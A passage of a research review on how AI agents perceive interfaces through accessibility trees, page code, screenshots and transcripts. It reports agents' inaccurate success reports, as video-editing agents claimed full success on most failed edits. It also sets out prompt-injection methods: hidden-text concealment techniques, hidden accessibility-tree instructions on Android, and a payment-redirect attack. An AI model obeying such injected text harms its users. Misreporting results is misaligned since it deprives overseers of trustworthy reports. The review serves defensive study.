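The difference between the two columns can't be read as seven years of progress, because the datasets also differ in how researchers captured the screens and in the version of Android. AndroidControl's apps were chosen to support demonstrations, and Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich think they are probably better maintained than Rico's broad sample. Even in the newer dataset, about 43% of the elements that need a description under the rule have none.

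### Easier targets in the demonstrations

AndroidControl also records the coordinates of each tap people made while carrying out their tasks, but not which element they touched, so Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich worked out which element lay under each tap. They then compared 26,205 touched elements with about 3.6 million others on the same screens.

Among tappable graphics without text, 70.0% of the touched elements had a description, compared with 61.0% of the untouched ones. About 5.5 points of this difference arose because taps fell more often on screens with well-described icons, and the other 3.5 came from the choice of element within a screen. Among all clickable elements that needed a description, the touched ones had one more often, by 3.3 points. Among all elements that needed a description, clickable or not, the touched ones had one less often, by 2.7 points, but most of the untouched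 elements in that comparison were images that could not be tapped.

Benchmarks built from such demonstrations may therefore overstate how well agents that read the tree perform, since the tasks favour icons that the tree identifies. Whether they do depends on what agents encounter in real use, which the audit could not test. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest reporting an agent's success separately for targets with and without descriptions.

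The study found no link between poor coverage on an app's first screen and longer demonstrations. We can infer little about agents from this, because the demonstrators were people looking at the screen, and a missing description wouldn't have slowed them down.

Web benchmarks may have a related problem. Kwon and Lee note that the accessibility trees in WebArena are consistently good, which allows controlled comparisons, while the quality of trees on live sites varies.

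### Names on the web

HTTP Archive's *Accessibility* (2025) draws on a monthly crawl of about 17 million websites. Around 25% of form inputs had no accessible name from any source, and another quarter took their name only from placeholder text, the example shown inside an empty field. Among buttons, 9% on desktop pages and 11% on mobile pages also had no accessible name.

WebAIM (2025), a web accessibility organisation, tested the home pages of a million popular sites and found that 34.2% of form inputs lacked a proper label. It does not accept placeholder text as a label, and its sample is different, so the two figures for inputs are not directly comparable. WebAIM also found that 18.5% of images had no alternative text (the written description in an image's code). Of the images with alternative text, 13.4% had text of doubtful use, such as "graphic", a file name or a repeat of nearby text.

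Web pages' text proxies are not clearly improving. According to WebAIM's *tolerating inaccessibility* (2026), the average home page had 56.1 detectable accessibility errors, up from 51 the year before. But this total is a poor measure of the quality of a page's text proxy. In the 2025 survey, 29.6 of the 51 errors were text too faint against its background, which is a problem for people with weak eyesight but doesn't affect an agent reading the accessibility tree.

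Developers also remove elements from the accessibility tree on purpose. About 66% of the sites in HTTP Archive's crawl use `aria-hidden`, and WebAIM counted an average of 18 uses per home page. The attribute is meant for decorative or redundant content, such as an icon beside a word with the same meaning. Neither survey measures how often it hides something an agent would need.

### Content that never becomes an element

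Label audits count the elements in the accessibility tree that have no name. They miss anything the program paints directly onto the screen, because the tree has no element for it.

*TACTILE* (Liu, Zhong and Shi, 2026) describes a tool that lets agents control desktop programs through the accessibility tree where possible and through images elsewhere. The paper lists custom canvases, remote desktops, media timelines and embedded web views among the places where an agent may need images. In the video editor CapCut, the tree includes menus, dialogs and some buttons, but the agent has to operate the timeline, the preview and the handles for trimming a clip by sight. In the messaging program WeChat, reading the conversation itself often requires text recognition. These observations come from a few programs, and the paper doesn't estimate how common such gaps are.

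Even an operating system's own tools can have controls that are missing from their text descriptions. *ScaleCUA* (2025), a project that collected training data for agents, found that several built-in macOS utilities draw controls in private layers with no corresponding accessibility tree, most notably System Settings, where an agent could change how the whole computer behaves. *ScaleCUA* recovers the missing controls by running a vision model over screenshots.

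Layout is harder to count because it belongs to no single element. *CanvasObs* (2026), a paper on agents that edit large digital whiteboards, cites earlier work showing that grouping, alignment and proximity carry meaning beyond the content of the items. Suppose a team has arranged twenty notes in two clusters without headings, with ideas to keep on the left and ideas to drop on the right. A list of the notes' text would include every word but omit the team's decision. A harness can add coordinates, but the agent must then work out the clusters from them. Similarly, if an accountant marks unpaid invoices only by shading their rows red, a tree without colours does not distinguish them from the other invoices.

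Tables are a partial exception, because HTML lets developers mark which heading belongs to which column. But WebAIM found valid data-table markup on only 16.6% of 972,746 tables. Some of the others may have been used only for page layout.

### Trees that are out of date

A tree can also go out of date moments after the harness captures it. Many sites load content only after the user scrolls, opens a menu or submits a form. For this reason, *Are We There Yet?* (2026), a study of agents for blind computer users, cautions that the DOM or accessibility tree may not reflect the complete or current interface. *Navigation Alone Is Not Enough* (2026) describes the equivalent problem for screen reader users, when one part of a page changes while they are attending to another.

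Liu and colleagues report that while an agent scheduled a meeting in the video-call program Zoom, reading the tree took between 0.24 and 0.85 seconds each time. In that time a notice can appear or a list can reorder itself, and the model then needs more time to choose an action. With the date picker open, the tree had 468 elements. A large tree also increases the need for the harness to filter, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their filter can drop an element that later matters.

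Screenshots can go stale too. Staleness is a particular problem for an overseer who later reads a saved tree, because the file doesn't show whether the page had changed by the time the agent clicked.

### Text that visitors do not see

The proxy also contains text that the rendered view lacks, most of it harmless. Developers often write extra labels for blind users and use style rules to hide them from the visible page. A link that reads "More" on screen might read "More about delivery charges" in the proxy, so the agent has more information about the link than a sighted visitor does.

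*The Browser Sensorium* (Kind, 2025) includes an extreme example, a test page on which a style rule hides the original content and a script then draws a "not found" message. A visitor sees only that message on an otherwise empty page, and so did ChatGPT's agent mode, which worked from the rendered page. Claude Code, which read the HTML, reported a page of poetry and the poem on it. The two agents could give their users contradictory accounts of the same address, even though each accurately described what it had read.

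*Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) measured how common hidden text is in 142.7 million problem reports, proposed changes and comments on GitHub, the main site where programmers share code and discuss changes to it. People can include notes in these texts that GitHub doesn't display, but an agent that receives the raw text gets them too. Not counting routine markers left by automated tools, 4.9 million of the items (3.4%) contained hidden text.

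Only 2,281 items had hidden text addressed to an AI system, about 16 per million. Two thirds of these came from projects coordinating their own agents, and 43 were attacks on someone else's agent. Most hidden text consists of leftover template instructions, disabled passages and markers for software, so its presence is very weak evidence of an attack. However, Nakibly and Babo found that the rate of AI-directed hidden text in new problem reports and proposed changes more than doubled between June and September 2026, from 7.0 to 15.4 per million.

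### Injected instructions on the live web

Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched the public web for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injections. The search covered 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts, about half of an October 2025 snapshot by the public archive Common Crawl. They reviewed the matches, some of them in groups, to exclude tutorials, news articles and other pages that only discuss prompt injection. This left 9,676 pages on 285 hosts, or about 8 pages per million.

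With further cases from two search engines for internet-connected machines, the collection grew to 15,387 instances. Khodayari and colleagues classify about 87% of them as invisible to people. Some 70% are in places that browsers never draw, such as code comments, data for search engines and HTTP headers (technical information that a server sends along with a page). The rest of the invisible instances are in ordinary page elements, where the methods of concealment fall into four groups:

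- preventing the browser from drawing the text
- making it too small or too faint to notice
- placing it outside the visible area
- covering it with something else

The estimate that 87% of instances are invisible to people is probably a little high. The test for faintness flags text with a contrast ratio below 4.5 to 1, which is the accessibility standard for ordinary text, but people can still read some text that fails it. WebAIM found text below the standard on 79.1% of home pages, and most of it was presumably meant to be read. The test for position may also flag text that a visitor could reach by scrolling. These doubts apply only to the instances in page elements, so at least about 70% of all instances are invisible to people.

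A text-reading agent would not receive all of these instructions either. About half of the instances are in HTTP headers, which are in neither the DOM nor the accessibility tree. Comments are in the DOM but not in the tree. An agent that reads the tree could encounter at most roughly 30% of the collection, the part in ordinary page elements, and would miss any text there that is set not to render.

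Many of the instructions are defensive, such as those meant to expose automated visitors or forbid the reuse of personal information. The largest group tries to make the reading system produce rubbish. Only 13 instances try to extract secrets. Just 54 templates account for 95% of the collection. But the search could find only known phrasings, mostly in English, and no instructions inside images, so the true prevalence is higher. Prevalence also doesn't show how often agents obey, which takes experiments to establish.

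When an agent obeys such an instruction, a person who opens the page to investigate will usually see nothing that explains the agent's behaviour. The rendered view normally contains more information than the raw text, but here the overseer needs both.

### Pages that change with the reader

A site can also send an agent a different page from the one it sends a person. Programs that fetch pages normally give a name, such as "ChatGPT-User", and the site can choose its response based on that name. In *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, Chen, Chen and Karray (2026) requested pages from 4,705 popular sites in October 2026, as an ordinary browser and under a range of other names. They fetched each page three times as the browser to measure how much it varied on its own.

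When the program called itself ChatGPT-User, it received the same page on 74% of sites, an altered page on 5% and a refusal on 21%. An invented research bot also received altered pages on 2.9% of sites, so most of the alterations had little to do with AI. Sites refused the program largely because its identity was unproven. When Chen and colleagues used Anthropic's own page-fetching service, which sites can verify by its network address, it received 77% of the pages denied to an unverified program using the same name.

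Text meant only for AI systems was rare. Chen and colleagues found four sites that addressed AI systems in the version of a page sent to the agent but not in the version sent to the browser. Three provided documentation. The fourth, a major news publisher, sent AI programs a page with a bank's sponsored text that browsers did not receive. The comparison covered only text, so it would have missed a swapped image. Because agents and browsers can receive different pages, an overseer cannot reliably check what an agent read by reopening the address. The harness has to save the page as the agent received it.

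### Speech transcripts

Web video rarely comes with text an agent can read from the page. HTTP Archive found that fewer than 1% of sites use the standard HTML element for captions and subtitles, partly because many video platforms deliver captions and subtitles in other ways. An agent that works with video therefore usually depends on speech recognition.

The standard measure of a transcript's quality is its word error rate. An evaluator compares the transcript with a careful human one and counts the words that the software replaced (S), dropped (D) or inserted (I). The total is then divided by the number of words in the human version (N):

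```
word error rate = (S + D + I) / N
```

Word error rate counts all words equally, so a transcript can have a very low error rate and still reverse the speaker's meaning. Suppose a witness speaks 200 words, including "I did not sign the second contract", and the transcription software drops only "not". The word error rate is 0.5%, the same as if the software had dropped an "um". An overseer who reads only the transcript has no reason to suspect the error.

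Many transcription systems deliberately leave out hesitations, repetitions and false starts to make the text easier to read. This suits someone who wants minutes of a meeting, but an editor looking for stumbles to cut will not find them in the text. Evaluators often remove hesitations from both the system's transcript and the reference transcript before comparing them, so omitting them does not affect the score.

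Speech recognition systems built on generative models sometimes insert fluent phrases during silence or background noise. These are harder for a reviewer to catch than garbled words, which tend to look wrong on the page, because an invented sentence may read as naturally as the real ones around it. The reviewer can only tell whether anyone said it by checking the recording.

The word error rate also leaves out much of what an editing agent needs. It doesn't measure timing, so a transcript with every word correct can still mark the end of a word a fifth of a second early, and a cut there would clip the speech. It also doesn't count the music, expressions and camera movement missing from a transcript of speech.

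## Experiments with web and desktop agents given different views

To test whether an agent would do better with another view, researchers give agents the same tasks and change what the agents see: the accessibility tree, the page's code, a screenshot or some combination. Audits can't show this because they only count what a text proxy leaves out.

Three benchmarks shaped these comparisons. In WebArena (2023), a set of realistic test websites, the main agents read accessibility trees. VisualWebArena (2024) added web tasks that depend on images. In OSWorld (2024), agents operate real desktop applications from screenshots, accessibility trees or both, and a program checks the result.

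### Trees and screenshots on the desktop

*A11y-Compressor* (Takeshita, Kawada and colleagues, 2026) tested one open model, Qwen3-VL-32B, on 358 OSWorld tasks. The agent had two attempts at each task, with up to 15 steps per attempt, and a task counted as solved if either attempt succeeded.

| What the agent received | Tasks completed |
| --- | --- |
| Screenshot | 7.0% |
| Accessibility tree, flattened into a list | 15.6% |
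| Lines of that list chosen by a second model | 15.1% |
| The list reorganised by fixed rules | 20.7% |

The tree more than doubled the success rate, but some of the gain probably came from better aim rather than from knowing more about what was on the screen. The agent clicked by giving coordinates, which it had to estimate from the screenshot, whereas the tree listed each element's position and size.

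The last row is harder to explain by aim alone. The rules separate dialogs from the page behind them, remove duplicates, give the centre of each element instead of its corner, and group elements by region. They cut the average input from 8,758 tokens to 1,910. A program computes the new text from the trees, so the text adds no observation of the screen, although the rules encode their designers' knowledge of each application. As the theory predicts, one text can be more useful than another without being more informative. The gain was about 18 tasks, and it appeared only when Takeshita and colleagues applied all three groups of rules together, since no group beat the plain list on its own.

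The low score for screenshots reflects the model and the step limit more than the use of screenshots. *A11y-CUA Dataset* (Gubbi Mohanbabu, Natalie and colleagues, 2026) cites a score of 62.9% on OSWorld for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which works from the screen, with up to 100 steps.

Newer models do better still. *OS-Omni* (Shen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 300 longer tasks across desktop, phone and web, giving them only screenshots. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average success rate, 68.5%, compared with 77.3% for people. On Linux, Gemini 4 Argon completed 95.8% of the tasks, while people completed 74.6%, but no model got above 41.7% on iPhones. Qwen 3.8 27B, one of the smaller models, averaged 1.2% with the same kind of input.

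Shen and colleagues report results only for screenshots, although their harness can also supply trees. It is therefore unclear whether the strongest current models would still benefit from a tree.

### The same websites in six designs

Ishmam and Marino rebuilt an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, each in six designs from different eras of the web. They kept the content and the 231 goals the same in every design, which gave 1,386 tasks, and set aside 768 of these for training. The table shows average success across the six designs for three small open models that had no training on these sites.

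| Model | Page code | Accessibility tree | Screenshot | Screenshot with numbered boxes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen-3 VL 8B | 24.3% | 23.0% | 0.6% | 11.9% |
| Qwen-3 VL 8B Thinking | 12.6% | 12.8% | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 15.3% | 18.3% | 8.8% | 11.0% |

Comparing text with the numbered boxes is fairer than comparing it with the plain screenshot, because the boxes let the agent choose a labelled element, much as it does with a tree. All three models still scored higher with text, but they were all far below people, who reached 97.1%.

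The advantage of text shrank in the shop, where many goals require looking at product images. Qwen-3 VL 8B completed 18.1% of the shop tasks with the tree and 15.2% with numbered boxes, a gap of 3 points instead of 11. The gap also narrowed for Gemma, and the Thinking model did slightly better with the boxes.

The site's design also mattered. Qwen-3 VL 8B ranged from 2.6% on one design to 21.4% on another with numbered boxes, but only from 19.4% to 27.5% with the tree. Ishmam and Marino suggest that a site's appearance changes more between eras than its code does. However, Gemma varied almost as much with the tree as with the boxes.

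Training can also make an agent that reads text less robust to design changes. Ishmam and Marino trained a text-only model, Qwen-3 4B, on successful runs in the oldest design. It then completed 23.0% of tasks in that design but only 9.7% in the fifth, which imitates a modern website. Before the training, it had completed 18.8% of tasks in the fifth design. The model had apparently learned habits specific to one layout, even though it never saw the page.

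Agents scored about the same with page code as with the accessibility tree in these tests, but similar averages can hide opposite effects on different tasks. *Read More, Think More* (2026) compared the two on 330 tasks in WorkArena, a benchmark that uses business software in the browser. The page code, which in this study also included layout information, helped agents filter and sort lists and read charts, but made them worse at creating records, searching a knowledge base and ordering from a catalogue.

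One plausible reason is that filling in a form takes little more than its labelled fields, so the extra code is mostly clutter, while lists and charts depend on details that the tree drops. The model's ability to cope with clutter also matters. Within a family, smaller models' performance tended to suffer more from the switch to page code, and models allowed more reasoning made better use of the code. Shortening the observation for a weak model may therefore remove information that a stronger one could use.

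### When the controls change too

Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues gave agents 60 everyday tasks in Windows programs and on the web, such as making a chart or changing a video's speed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 78.3% of them under normal conditions, 41.7% in a condition meant to approximate screen-reader use, and 28.3% in one meant to approximate magnifier use.

The 41.7% success rate shows how badly the agent coped with a keyboard and no mouse. It isn't the success rate of an agent that works from text. Although a screen reader was running, the agent still received an image of the full desktop, so its view was almost unchanged.

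With the magnifier, the agent saw only part of the desktop at a time, at 150% of normal size, and its success rate fell even though the step limit rose from 50 to 100. The paper's breakdown by type of task doesn't seem to match the 28.3% total, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain. A second model, Qwen3-VL-32B, kept giving coordinates for the full screen when it could see only the magnified part, so its clicks landed in the wrong places. It completed 20% of the tasks under normal conditions and none in either restricted condition.

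The human participants provide better evidence of what can be done through text. Eight blind and low-vision people using screen readers and keyboards completed about 85% of the same tasks, while eight sighted people completed 99%. Most of the tasks were therefore possible through a text proxy, at least for people with years of practice. The blind and low-vision participants took more than twice as long as the sighted group, partly because they waited for the screen reader to confirm what had happened and sometimes repeated an action to make sure. The agents seldom made such checks.

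Text interfaces produced a much larger gain in *Programming with Pixels* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2026). Agents worked on 300 software tasks in a code editor, at first using only the mouse, the keyboard and screenshots with labelled elements. The best agent, which used Claude Sonnet 4, completed 22.9%. Aggarwal and Welleck then gave it commands that take and return text, for reading and editing files and running programs. With these it completed 50.7%, slightly more than a specialised programming agent that worked entirely through text (48.8%).

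This experiment changed how the agent could act as well as what it could see. To edit a line through the editor, an agent has to find the line, click in the right place and type. A text command does the same in one step, which matters because each task had a limit of 20 steps. When agents could use text commands, their success rate on one set of simple programming exercises rose from 25% to 100%, and they didn't use the graphical interface at all.

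The text commands didn't help with tasks that involved operating the editor itself, such as changing settings and installing extensions. Agents scored 40.0% on these tasks without the commands and 38.3% with them. When agents had to write code that reproduced the appearance of a web page, they still used the graphical interface for 87.5% of their actions, even though the commands were available. They often used it to compare their version with the original. They could write the code through text, but they needed to see the rendered page to check whether it looked right.

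### How the errors arise

Success rates don't show why an agent failed. Individual runs do, and several causes recur.

One weakness Liu and colleagues list in the trees their tool reads is that some controls have a role but no name. An agent that needs such a control has to guess, like the agent with the two unlabelled mail buttons. It is hard to say how often this makes real agents fail, because benchmarks rarely separate named targets from unnamed ones.

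An agent can also act wrongly when the text names a control correctly. *Are We There Yet?* traces a run in which the text identified "Layout" as a tab button, but the agent issued a command that treated it as an incompatible kind of control. In another run, the user asked for a 3D pie chart and the interface offered both 2D and 3D versions, but the agent chose the first one. The text was adequate in both cases, so an overseer could have caught the errors by reading it.

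Takeshita and colleagues describe an agent that had to search for a flight from New York to Chicago while a privacy dialog covered the airline's booking form. The tree the agent read listed the dialog's buttons and the form's fields at the same level and didn't show which were in front. The agent noticed that the form had the wrong departure airport and clicked on that field, but the dialog blocked the click.

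With a screenshot, the agent recognised the dialog but missed its button. With the reorganised text, which put the dialog under its own heading, it set two switches, confirmed the choice and went on to the form. This is one run on one page, but it separates two problems that success rates combine. The agent could tell from the screenshot what was in the way, but not exactly where to click. The tree gave it the positions but left out the order of the layers.

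An agent's view can also be truncated or stale, so that it loses information its text once contained. In a spreadsheet task from *Are We There Yet?*, the agent created a new worksheet and then had to go back to the "previous tab". It had lost track of which sheet had been active, so it couldn't tell which tab the user meant. Harnesses that keep only the latest observation make this kind of mistake more likely.

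Removing lines that seem irrelevant carries a similar risk. When Takeshita and colleagues had a second model choose which lines to keep, success on email tasks fell from 4 in 15 to 2 in 15, though it rose slightly for the code editor. These numbers are too small to establish much, but their explanation for the drop is sensible: early in a task the agent is still exploring, and nobody yet knows which lines will matter.

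Screenshots can go out of date, just as trees can. *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (2026) demonstrates an attack by a malicious program already running on the user's computer. After the agent captures a screenshot of a shop's payment page, the program alters the page without changing its appearance. The agent clicks "Place Order" and reports doing so, but the order goes to the attacker. A second look at the screen would not have revealed the change, but someone who inspected the page's code just before the click could have found it.

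An agent may issue a sensible command and wrongly assume that it worked. Aggarwal and Welleck show an agent trying to change a setting for a tool that checks Python code. The agent said the input field now contained the new value, but the screen showed only the search results for the setting. In another run, the agent typed "50" into the search bar instead of the field for line width. A log of only the typed text would look the same whichever box the text went into.

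Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues found that agents in all three of their conditions often completed every step except the last, for example exporting a document to PDF without pressing "Save". Shen and colleagues report the same kind of failure in much newer models, where the screen looks right but the program has not saved the change. The rendered view is itself a poor proxy in these cases, and looking for the saved file is the reliable check.

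Repeating an action that seems to have failed is not safe, because the first attempt may have worked. In a simulated bank that Shen and colleagues built, one agent submitted the same transfer twice.

### Instructions hidden from people

The experiments so far concern text that leaves out information shown on the screen. Agents can also go wrong when their text includes things the screen doesn't show, such as the many prompt injections on the live web that visitors can't see.

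Deivasigamani, Alvi and colleagues (2026), in *Not an A11y*, tested how often agents on Android phones obey injected text. They used two agent systems, MobileRun and Mobile-Use, each with two open models, Gemma4:31B and Qwen3.6:35B. In most tests, the injected text was an instruction to abandon the task, open the phone's settings and retrieve the device's build number. An attack counted as successful only if the agent disclosed the number. The researchers placed the text in notifications, web pages, calendar entries, contact notes and elsewhere. Across all locations, attacks on MobileRun succeeded in 82% of trials with Gemma and 54% with Qwen, and attacks on Mobile-Use succeeded in 75% with Gemma and 15% with Qwen.

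One test used an app that displayed harmless content but had an instruction in its accessibility tree that never appeared on the screen. MobileRun obeyed the instruction in 19 of 20 trials with Gemma and 13 of 20 with Qwen. Mobile-Use obeyed it in 4 of 5 trials with Gemma and 2 of 5 with Qwen. A person watching the phone would have seen the agent leave the app for no apparent reason.

An agent that also receives a screenshot could in principle notice that the hidden instruction doesn't appear in it. MobileRun can work with or without screenshots, so the study tests this directly. The hidden instruction succeeded in 16 of 20 trials without screenshots and in 16 of 20 with them (totals calculated from the published rates for the two models). The agents with screenshots had the evidence they needed but apparently didn't compare the two views.

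Screenshots may have helped more against instructions that people could see. Attacks through notifications succeeded in 15 of 20 trials without screenshots and in 6 of 20 with them. Perhaps the picture made it clearer that the text was only a notification. But with several kinds of attack and five trials in each configuration, some large differences will arise by chance. Averaged over all attacks, screenshots lowered the success rate in three of the four pairings of model and operating mode. The largest drop was from 89% to 62%, and in the fourth pairing the rate rose from 85% to 90%. Deivasigamani and colleagues also warn that traces of earlier trials, such as a settings page left open, may have made later attacks easier.

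*When Agents See Differently* (2026) points out that an agent working only from screenshots would never receive an instruction confined to the accessibility tree. But it can read very faint text that a person overlooks. In *(A)I Sees What You Don't* (2026), six vision models read text at between 2% and 20% opacity in at least 18 of every 20 trials. The trials didn't test whether the models would follow instructions written this way, but they show that switching from accessibility trees to screenshots doesn't guarantee that the agent and the user see the same words.

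### A test in which screenshots made no clear difference

Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, tested injected instructions on copies of six popular websites, including Gmail, Amazon and LinkedIn. They combined 18 ordinary tasks with 35 versions of an injected message that urged the agent to click a button or link. In the main experiment, they ran each of six models on all 630 combinations, with the agents reading accessibility trees. The agent clicked, which counted as a successful attack, in 25% of cases, ranging from 13% for GPT-5 to 43% for DeepSeek-R1.

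Korgul and colleagues then checked whether their choice of trees had affected the results. They ran Gemini 2.5 Flash on the copy of Google Calendar, with the tree alone and with the tree plus a screenshot.

| | Runs | Attacks that succeeded | User's task completed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tree only | 104 | 8.7% | 12.5% |
| Tree and screenshot | 105 | 10.5% | 8.6% |

Neither difference is statistically significant. This is important evidence against the idea that a richer view makes an agent better or safer, partly because the design is simple. The agent kept its tree and gained a picture, whereas many of the other experiments replaced one view with another.

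The form of the injected message had a much larger effect on the same model. In a separate comparison on the copy of Gmail, Gemini 2.5 Flash clicked 66% of injected buttons but only 9% of injected links.

The comparison can't rule out a moderate effect of screenshots. With about 105 runs in each condition, a rough 95% interval for the change runs from 6 points lower to 10 points higher for attack success, and from 12 points lower to 4 points higher for task completion. The test covers one model on one site, and the agent completed so few tasks with either view that the test is weak evidence about agents that can do the job. The paper's main text mentions very small differences across trees, screenshots and page code, but the appendix gives figures only for the comparison above and explains that the researchers ruled out page code because of its length.

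The injected messages were also visible, in places such as an event's address. The tree and the screenshot contained the same instruction, so the screenshot gave the agent no new reason to distrust it. The result for hidden text on Android is in some ways more discouraging, because there the screenshot did provide such a reason. Both studies suggest that these agents failed mainly because they treated text from a page or an app as an instruction, and a second view doesn't correct that.

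### What changes along with the view

Text helped most when the work was itself text, as in programming, or when a model was poor at turning a picture into a precise click. Its advantage shrank or vanished when the task depended on product images, the appearance of a page or the controls of a graphical editor. Text did harm when it hid that one element covered another, or when it contained instructions that the user couldn't see. The experiments support the common practice of combining trees with screenshots for tasks that need visual information, but they don't show that the combination makes agents more secure.

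Few of these experiments change only what the agent sees. Replacing a screenshot with a tree often also spares the agent from estimating coordinates, and switching to file commands replaces long series of clicks. The length of the input changes too, and results with the reorganised OSWorld text show that length and order can affect performance even when the underlying observation is the same. A cleaner experiment would keep the commands, the step limit and the list of elements fixed, and add or remove only the picture.

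The tasks chosen may also favour text if they resemble the Android demonstrations that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich audited, in which people tended to tap the better-described icons.

The choice of models also limits these findings. Most direct comparisons between trees and screenshots used small open models or models from 2025, while Shen and colleagues tested much stronger ones with screenshots alone. Better vision should reduce text's advantage in aiming, but it would not help an agent that never receives the picture. The transfer submitted twice also shows that strong models can still lose track of what their actions have done.

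## Experiments with media-editing agents

A web page comes with a tree of elements, even if an incomplete one, but footage has no equivalent, so an agent that edits video has to make its own text proxy before it can start. Most published tests use coding agents, such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, which work by writing and running commands. Their harnesses usually let the model read text and open still images, but not play video or audio.

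### How an agent edits a film it cannot watch

The work usually goes like this:

1. The agent runs a program that reports each file's length, resolution and frame rate.
2. It extracts stills at regular intervals with FFmpeg, a command-line program for processing video, and tiles them into one image, a contact sheet.
3. It transcribes the speech. For other sounds it can measure loudness or draw a waveform.
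4. It writes an edit list of the time ranges to keep from each file, in order.
5. FFmpeg cuts and joins those ranges into a new file, the render.
6. The agent checks the render with more stills, another transcript and more measurements.

*VIVID* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that made a teaser for the film *In the Mood for Love*. The agent began with only 24 stills from 94 minutes of film, about one every four minutes, and then transcribed selected passages.

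Cutting also moves everything that follows, so the agent has to convert between times in the render and times in the source. If a segment starts at time a in the source and time o in the render, and plays at speed r, then

```
source time = a + r × (render time − o)
```

An invented example shows what can go wrong. A baker tells an interviewer how her shop survived, and the agent has to make a short clip. The transcript includes these lines, with times in seconds:

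```
12.0–14.6  "We nearly lost the shop that winter."
14.9–16.2  "Sorry, can I start that again?"
43.0–46.1  "Then the whole street turned up."
```

The agent keeps the first and third lines. The render lasts 5.7 seconds, and a new transcript of it contains exactly those two lines.

The baker's apron disappears at the cut because she took it off between the two takes. If the agent checks one still per second, it could notice the change, since the apron is in the stills at 0, 1 and 2 seconds but not in those at 3, 4 and 5. The formula would trace the still at 3 seconds to 43.4 seconds in the source. Just before the cut, at 2.3 seconds, the baker glances at a lorry through the window, but the glance falls between two stills. The sound of the lorry's engine grows louder during the first sentence and stops abruptly when the second begins. Neither the stills nor the transcript record this, although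 a plot of the loudness might show a sudden drop.

An overseer who reads only the edit list and the transcript cannot detect any of the three faults, because a clean recording would have produced the same text.

### A test on complete editing jobs

Gupta, Arora and Tankala (2026), in *TIMELINE-BENCH*, gave agents 56 video-editing projects, each with raw material and a written brief. They bought 11 of the projects, took 15 from a public collection of editing exercises and commissioned 30 from an editing agency. In one project, the agent has to make a one-minute brand film from about four hours of footage. In another, it has to make a travel commercial mostly from 603 photographs. Each project also has a reference edit, a finished version made by a person, which the agents never saw.

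Fifteen of the 16 agents were coding agents. Ten models ran in the open-source harness OpenCode, and four of them also ran in their developers' own harnesses. The fifteenth coding agent received 1,909 words of general editing advice. The sixteenth agent operated a video editor, DaVinci Resolve, through the screen. Each agent tried each job once, for 896 runs in total.

| Tests | What they check | Who or what decides |
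| --- | --- | --- |
| Delivery (4 per job) | The file exists, and its picture, sound and length match the brief | A program |
| Content (6 per job) | Faults such as long silences, frozen pictures and repeated footage | A program |
| Brief (1 to 6 per job) | Explicit requirements, such as a line that someone must speak | A program for 153 of the 180 tests, a vote of three models for the rest |
| Quality (1 per job) | Whether the edit is good enough compared with the reference edit | Scores from three models, calibrated on human editors |

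A job counted as resolved only if the agent's video passed every test, which happened in 125 runs (14.0%). The highest-scoring agent, GPT-6 Astra in Codex with the editing advice, resolved 15 of the 56 jobs (26.8%). Each agent attempted each job only once, so its rate is uncertain by about 11 percentage points, and the results don't show which of the leading agents is best.

Of the 771 unresolved runs, 562 failed only the quality test. An overseer who relied on the other tests would have approved 687 runs, including these 562.

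Making a poor video edit is a different kind of failure from deleting the wrong email. Gupta and colleagues set a high bar for quality by hiring 43 professional video editors, who watched each agent's edit and the reference edit in full, with sound, without knowing which was which. In 2,582 usable judgments, the editors preferred the reference edit 83.5% of the time and the agent's edit 11.1% of the time, and had no meaningful preference in the rest. Many of the agents' films were competent but dull. When editors preferred the reference edit and left a note, 95% of the notes praised something in it, but only 44% named any problem in the agent's version.

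### What the agents perceived and reported

The coding agents spent 54% of their actions examining the source material, 9% building the edit and 17% checking it. Stills and contact sheets accounted for 83% of their reads with the harness's own file-reading tools. They followed the sound through transcripts and measurements of its level. GPT models in Codex also printed stretches of audio as text characters, in up to 55 of an agent's 56 runs, although a model is unlikely to learn much from such text about how a recording sounds.

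Transcripts worked fairly well for finding words. The coding agents missed 5.9% of the spoken lines the briefs required, while the screen-operating agent, which could not hear or transcribe the footage, missed 41.5%. The test transcribes the finished video, so speech recognition errors may account for some of these misses.

Fourteen of the 15 coding agents checked their render in at least 86% of runs, but the agents mostly looked for technical defects. Only 5.5% of the problems agents reported after a check concerned pacing, story or the choice of shots, compared with 66% of the editors' notes.

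In their final reports, the agents claimed full success in 93% of all runs, and for 95.5% of the edits that failed at least one test. These claims therefore gave an overseer almost no information about whether an edit had worked.

### Other explanations for the failures

The gap between 5.9% and 41.5% can't be attributed to transcription alone, because the two agents also used different interfaces. The agent that missed more lines used GPT-6 Astra, one of the strongest models in the study, but had no command line. It therefore lacked FFmpeg as well as transcription, and it had to arrange clips on a timeline with a mouse.

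Operating professional editing software through its graphical interface is itself difficult for agents. *CutVerse* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that had only the screen, mouse and keyboard on 186 tasks in programs such as Premiere Pro and Photoshop. The agents completed 36.0% of the tasks. They were good at opening programs and exporting files but much worse at the editing itself. Timelines accounted for 46% of operations in the human demonstrations. An agent may know exactly which spoken line it needs and still leave it out of the edit by misplacing a clip.

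Some of the screen-operating agent's mistakes look like the result of not hearing the audio. When editors rejected its work, they reported leftover slates (the boards that identify a take), crew talk or repeated takes in 18.5% of cases, compared with 1.4% for the six agents they rated highest. One editor complained of hearing the command "Action!", which a transcript would probably have included. A cleaner experiment would give the same agent a transcript and keep the software the same.

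The agents also weren't told that their videos would be compared with a person's edit. Their instructions were only to complete the brief and follow its delivery requirements. This makes the contrast between 5.5% and 66% hard to interpret, because the agents were listing faults in one video, while the editors were explaining a choice between two.

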